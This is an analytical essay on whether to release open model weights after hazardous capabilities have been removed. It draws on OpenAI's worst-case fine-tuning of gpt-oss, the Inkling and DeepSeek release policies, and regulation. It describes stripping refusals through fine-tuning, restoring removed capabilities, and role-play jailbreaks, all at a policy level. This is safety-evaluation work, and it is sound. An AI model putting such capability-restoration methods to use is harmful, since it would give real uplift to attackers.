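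Even an accurate test of knowledge doesn't measure how much a model would help an attacker, who also has to turn facts into a plan, notice when a step has failed and fix it. Thinking Machines Lab tested its Inkling models for what they knew and whether they could use that knowledge in realistic settings. For some models, Anthropic uses uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. These trials take a lot of effort, and none of the removal studies discussed so far ran one. Researchers therefore know how removal changes test scores, but can only infer how it changes what a person could do with the model.

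High scores can also mislead. Epoch AI cites sceptics of the alarm about Mythos Preview, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed. This is a fair warning against inferring harm directly from benchmark scores, but it is less convincing as reassurance, because a quiet period after one launch is weak evidence of what happens once many people have copies without safeguards.

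### When the missing part is the bottleneck

Defenders of removal have a good reply even if most of this is true. An attack usually needs several things to go right, and a model that can't help with the hardest of them may be of little use to an attacker even if it helps with the rest.

A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose an attack has several steps whose chances of success are independent. Let $m_i$ be the attacker's chance of completing step $i$ with the model's help and $a_i$ the chance without it. If the attacker uses whichever is better at each step, the chance of completing the whole attack is

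$$P = \prod_i \max(m_i, a_i).$$

In a hypothetical example, an attack has four steps, and an attacker with the full model's help has an 80% chance of succeeding at each. Without that help, the chance is 60% at each of the first three steps and 10% at the last.

| Help available | Chance of completing all four steps |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| All four steps | 41% |
| All except the first | 31% |
| All except the last | 5% |

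Removing the model's help with the last step cancels most of what the model added. Removing its help with the first step achieves much less, because the attacker could probably have managed that step anyway. The protection fails if the attacker can get help with the last step from a textbook or another model. If that help raises the attacker's chance at the last step from 10% to 70%, the overall chance of success goes back up to 36%.

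Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk illustrate what might be holding back a would-be weapon maker. The lower one concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon. Existing texts contain at least part of the knowledge these people lack, so a filter can remove it, although this won't help much if the real obstacle is laboratory practice. The higher threshold concerns models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon. No document describes a weapon that doesn't exist yet, so there are no instructions to filter out. Removing the background knowledge might still slow such work down, but much of what the experts contribute is judgement and reasoning, which developers want their models to keep.

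In cybersecurity, the main obstacle for many attackers may be turning a flaw into a working exploit. A model like Opus 5, which is good at finding flaws and worse at exploiting them, would then favour defenders, who mostly need to find flaws so they can fix them. This is the best case for partial separation in this field, and it came from how Anthropic trained the model, not from deleting anything. It protects least against skilled attackers, who could use the model to find flaws and write the exploits themselves.

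## What recoverability means for the decision to release weights

A developer who has removed a hazardous capability must decide whether to publish the model even though someone with the right text can probably restore the capability. One view is that the developer should fine-tune the model as a determined attacker would, and publish it only if the hazardous capability stays below a fixed limit. Another is that only marginal risk matters, so a model that adds little to what people can already download is safe to publish. Some developers and researchers treat removal as one layer of defence and want access to widen in stages. Supporters of open release emphasize what defenders, researchers and smaller companies gain from having the weights.

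Many people hold more than one of these views. OpenAI, for example, considered both the worst case and marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025.

### Making gpt-oss as dangerous as possible

Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused harmful requests. Refusal rates describe the model as released, but an attacker can change the model afterwards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI instead tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as it could before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

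OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, describes removing refusals from frontier-scale models as uncertain and often damaging to performance, so OpenAI's success may partly reflect its expertise.

The researchers then trained the model further on biology, with access to a web browser. They compared the result with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

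| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about creating a threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly above all three |

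The fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 on average on four further tests run with SecureBio, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It scored above the expert baseline on long answers about creating a threat but below experts on debugging protocols.

In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version scored at or below o3's level. No model completed a task in the simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

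OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach "High" in either field, even after this training. That conclusion was reasonable for one model in 2025, but it provides little reassurance about later models, particularly in cybersecurity. Most of the failures there came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too early, which developers have been working hard to fix.

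### What the tests left out

OpenAI could release gpt-oss because even the strongest version it could make seemed too weak to be very dangerous, so the decision did not depend on removing anything. A developer whose full model is above the threshold can't use that argument. OpenAI had also filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving. They removed the refusals from both, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective, in contrast to the *Deep Ignorance* results.

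Wallace and colleagues also did not train the model on the documents the filter had removed, though they acknowledge that doing so might have raised its capabilities further. This attack is the most important one to try on a restricted variant, because an attacker would start by looking for the missing text.

The evaluation organisation METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered six urgent and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of them. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for what counts as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the fine-tuned model scored close to o3 in biology, but can't check how far either model was from the "High" threshold.

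The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. The threat model excluded actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result. An attacker could start from that version even if the company meant no harm.

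### Marginal risk and the release of Inkling

The argument for judging a release by its marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents no harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, and it denies everyone else the benefits. On this view, a developer should restrict a release only in proportion to the risk it adds.

OpenAI found that existing open models came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. This finding is most convincing for gpt-oss as released, without a browser. The maliciously fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open model tested. But Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other models in the same way, so they probably overstated the gap between gpt-oss and what an attacker could already make from them.

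Thinking Machines Lab made marginal risk the main question when it released Inkling in July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. The company ran three kinds of tests.

- Its own evaluations covered other kinds of misuse as well as dangerous knowledge, with inputs in text, images and audio.
- Four outside organisations tested the model before release. FAR.AI looked at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and cybersecurity, Apollo Research at loss of control, Scale AI at general misuse, and Handshake AI at vulnerable users.
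- A fine-tuning study estimated the worst case, using versions of the model with their refusals suppressed.

Thinking Machines Lab concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It did not think comparing capabilities was enough, so it also asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, could make a harmful capability easier to use. This question is a good addition to the marginal-risk test because two models with the same capability score can differ a lot in how many people can use them.

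The model card reports refusal scores but none for the chemical, biological or cyber tests, so readers can't judge how close the comparison was. It also says that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play, and recommends that developers who build on it add their own filters. This is sensible advice for honest companies, but an attacker can run the model without filters.

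### When each release becomes the next baseline

Marginal risk has a well-known weakness. Suppose that a score of 50 on some test marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous, that the best open model scores 40, and that developers consider an increase of 3 points acceptable. After $n$ such releases, the best open model scores

$$c_n = 40 + 3n.$$

The fourth release scores 52. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little, but together the releases have crossed the threshold. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators set a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

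A developer could combine the two by publishing a model only if

$$c \leq \min(b + \delta,\; T),$$

where $c$ is what the model can do after determined fine-tuning, $b$ is what the best available open model can do after the same treatment, $\delta$ is the acceptable increase and $T$ is the fixed limit. This stops the ratchet if every developer follows the rule. If one doesn't, $b$ can still pass $T$. The others would then be withholding models that add almost nothing to the danger, which is the waste that marginal-risk reasoning was supposed to prevent.

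I think the defenders of marginal risk are right about that last case, considered as a single decision.

Reasoning this way becomes a problem when every developer does it, because each decision raises the baseline for the others. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to release. A fixed limit therefore works much better as a shared standard than as one company's policy.

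Restricted variants complicate the baseline further. Suppose a developer publishes a variant that scores 30, and an attacker can restore it to 60 for a few hundred dollars. The next developer would understate what attackers already have by recording the variant as a 30. If they record it as a 60 instead, the restricted release has raised the baseline almost as much as publishing the full model would have.

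Closed models are also a questionable baseline. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what an attacker might get by tricking a hosted model. But a developer can fix or withdraw a hosted model, so the help attackers get from it may be temporary.

### Widening access in stages

Thinking Machines Lab proposes letting trusted defenders use a model first, so they can find and patch weaknesses. Vetted groups could then fine-tune it or study its internals, and the public could use a monitored version. The company would publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supported it. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged deployment, because a developer can still change the safeguards or the release plan if an unexpected use appears.

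Z.AI released GLM-5.3 roughly this way in 2026. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.AI, report that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, access then widened, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This is therefore the company's own account. Staging may have given defenders a head start, but tests by Fasano and colleagues showed that it did not make the published model's safeguards hard to bypass.

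For a restricted variant, the most useful step during these stages is to let outside teams, not only the method's inventors, try to restore the capability. If an outside team succeeds while the model is still hosted, the developer can keep the weights private and improve the removal.

Hosted fine-tuning can provide some of the benefits of open weights while the provider keeps the weights and can still revoke access. Thinking Machines Lab, which sells such a service, says hosted fine-tuning captures most of the benefits of openness but has a higher potential for misuse than ordinary hosted access. Tse and colleagues note that people can override a hosted model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. A provider would have to watch for customers trying to teach the model the removed subject.

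Even with staging, publishing the weights is irreversible. Thinking Machines Lab says it hasn't yet decided what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

### What openness provides

Supporters of open weights can point to benefits that a hosted model provides poorly or not at all. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to another company. Researchers can check a developer's claims, and speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt the model themselves. Defenders can keep working when a provider's filters block them, as Hugging Face did after the 2026 break-in. Open weights also help safety research, and Thinking Machines Lab argues that researchers had to study them directly to discover how shallow refusals are.

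There is less evidence on the economic effects. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the effects of advanced open models and relied on estimates for open science and open-source software. The *International AI Safety Report* lists the effect of open releases on competition as a key gap, since they could either spread or concentrate market power.

Most of these benefits don't require the hazardous capability. A restricted variant can still translate, write code and run inside a hospital, so someone who values openness can support releasing it but oppose releasing the full model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, takes a compatible position in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), where he calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Anthropic sells closed models, and some critics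 accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business.

The main exception is a defender who needs the missing capability. A vetted laboratory could use a hosted full model, but a small security team that fails the vetting, or can't send its data outside, would have no access to the capability.

### One decision worked through

Suppose a developer's model scores 70 on a test of how much it would help a novice make a known biological weapon, and the developer's danger threshold is 50. All the figures in this example are invented.

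| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Full model | 70 |
| Restricted variant at release | 30 |
| Restricted variant after determined fine-tuning | 62 |
| Best existing open model after the same treatment | 45 |

Restoring the removed capability to the restricted variant costs $20,000 in computing and takes three months to collect the text. The developer could publish the full model, publish only the restricted variant and host the full one for vetted users, or host both.

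Publishing the full model is the easiest option to reject because the model scores 20 points above the threshold and 25 points above anything an attacker can already make. Thinking Machines Lab and Amodei both see great value in open models, but neither defends publishing weights regardless of what the model can do.

The decision is harder for the restricted variant. Under the worst-case test, the developer should not publish it, because an attacker could raise its score to 62, above the limit of 50, for $20,000, which is far less than the budget OpenAI assumed for its attacker. Under the marginal-risk test, the attacker would gain 17 points over the best existing open model, so this test also rules out publishing unless the developer tolerates very large increases. A developer who compared only the scores at release, 30 for the variant and 45 for the best open model, would wrongly conclude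 that the variant adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

A supporter of staged release would host both versions, give only vetted users access to the full one, and ask outside teams to attack the restricted one. The weights could still be published later.

A supporter of open release might publish the restricted variant now, if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm:

$$B > p \times H.$$

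Here $B$ is the benefit of publishing the variant instead of only hosting it, $p$ is the added chance of a serious attack, and $H$ is the harm such an attack would cause. If $B$ is $50 million and $H$ is $10 billion, the developer should publish only when $p$ is below 0.5%. If the attack could start a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, the limit falls to 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. Nobody can currently estimate $p$ that precisely, so this calculation is more useful for showing what a developer has to believe to justify publishing than for making the decision.

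The answers change with different figures, though not always in the same direction.

| Change in the figures | Worst-case test | Marginal-risk test | Staged release | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning restores the variant only to 48 | Publish | Publish if a 3-point increase is acceptable | Publish once outside teams confirm the result | Stronger case for publishing |
| Recovery costs $20 million | Publish if the assumed attacker has less | Publish if few attackers could pay | Check whether anyone can do it more cheaply | Stronger case for publishing |
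| Another company publishes a model that reaches 61 | Don't publish | Publish | Depends on how well defenders have adapted | Stronger case for publishing |
| Suppliers screen all orders for dangerous DNA | Don't publish, unless the threshold rises | Depends on how much the variant still adds | Stronger case for publishing | Stronger case for publishing |

In this example, the recovered score matters more than the resources needed for recovery. Those resources hardly matter if the score is below the threshold, because even a successful attacker ends up with a model the developer considers acceptable. If the score is above the threshold, the difficulty of recovery protects people only as long as nobody who succeeds publishes the recovered model. None of the removal studies measured how much a recovered model would really help someone with a weapon, so a developer would have to estimate this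 score.

Hosting the full model makes $B$ less important for vetted laboratories, since they get the capability whether or not the developer publishes the variant. It also adds the risk of theft, so a developer who can't host securely may do better to give up the full version.

### The November 2026 framework

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse and colleagues, recommends that developers give auditors full access and test what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights, including by fine-tuning, editing or merging models. It also recommends comparing the model with existing open and closed ones, and repeating the affected tests when the training data, tools or planned form of release change.

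They sort models into three zones.

- Green: the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the model and for modified versions of it. The developer can publish the weights.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages.
- Red: the model crosses a line for unacceptable harm. The developer suspends the release.

Under this scheme, the restricted variant in the example would not qualify as green despite its low score at release, because its restored version is above the threshold. Tse and colleagues go further and argue that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower score than a hosted one, since more people can modify it and nobody can monitor them all.

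They call data filtering one of the most durable defences available, though not a complete one, and recommend combining it with others. They are much more sceptical of unlearning, and note that researchers have so far demonstrated removable modules built during pretraining only at small scale. They also want developers to report wider uncertainty about an open model's remaining risk, because safeguards may fail after release.

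Tse and colleagues leave the hardest judgement to the developer. They ask for a holistic assessment of the model's capabilities, its likely users, the conditions of use and society's ability to cope, but give no formula for combining them, so two companies could put the same restricted variant in different zones. They usefully warn that small increases can add up over successive releases, but suggest only that developers periodically review their thresholds.

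### How DeepSeek would decide

On 3 December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy that includes comparisons with other models and fixed limits. A model needs one approval for hosting and another for releasing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reports that DeepSeek would test every candidate for open release without the filters that protect its hosted service, and assign it one of three levels in each area of risk.

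| Level | Capability | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the best open model, but below the frontier | Further analysis against fixed red lines |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek, a major open-weight developer, would need an ethics committee's approval to release the weights of any L2 or L3 model, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek's policy explicitly allows it to pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

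The levels only partly limit the ratchet. DeepSeek has to check the red lines before publishing a model more capable than any existing open one, but if another company raises the baseline first, DeepSeek can follow at L1 with only a routine evaluation. Testing without filters is also weaker than testing after fine-tuning, because it shows what someone can do with the model on the day they download it. For a restricted variant, that may be far less than what they can do after restoring the missing subject.

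The policy's status is unclear. By 4 December, 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website.

### What laws require

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the models themselves. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including open ones. Tse and colleagues list model evaluations, adversarial testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity among the duties that apply to these open models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps companies meet their duties under the Act, but signing it is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories recognise that providers should assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously.

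Özcan and colleagues explain that, because providers can't monitor downloaded copies, the code encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later developers. This guidance favours methods that take effect before the download, such as deletion and training-data filtering, over separate filters that a user can leave out, but it doesn't establish how much resistance to fine-tuning is enough.

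Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model enough to significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk can become its provider, with a provider's duties. Restoring a hazardous capability could plausibly qualify. These duties may deter a company that wants to sell the restored model in Europe, but they will do little to stop an anonymous attacker. Tse and colleagues consider it still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

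Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US framework specifically for open weights as of July 2025. That January, President Trump had rescinded the previous administration's order on safety standards and reporting, and the main federal risk-management guidance was voluntary. A year later, Amodei cited reports that some officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models, and many technology companies signed a letter supporting open weights in response. Such a ban would not stop an attacker from downloading a model, and it would apply whether or not the developer had removed anything dangerous.

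Licence terms do not reliably prevent misuse either. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. Export controls may be more effective if governments apply them at the right points, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

After a release, platforms that host models can remove versions in which someone has restored a removed capability, and developers can search public copies for them. This could slow the capability's spread, especially among people who wouldn't know how to restore it themselves. It has no effect on copies that people keep or share privately.
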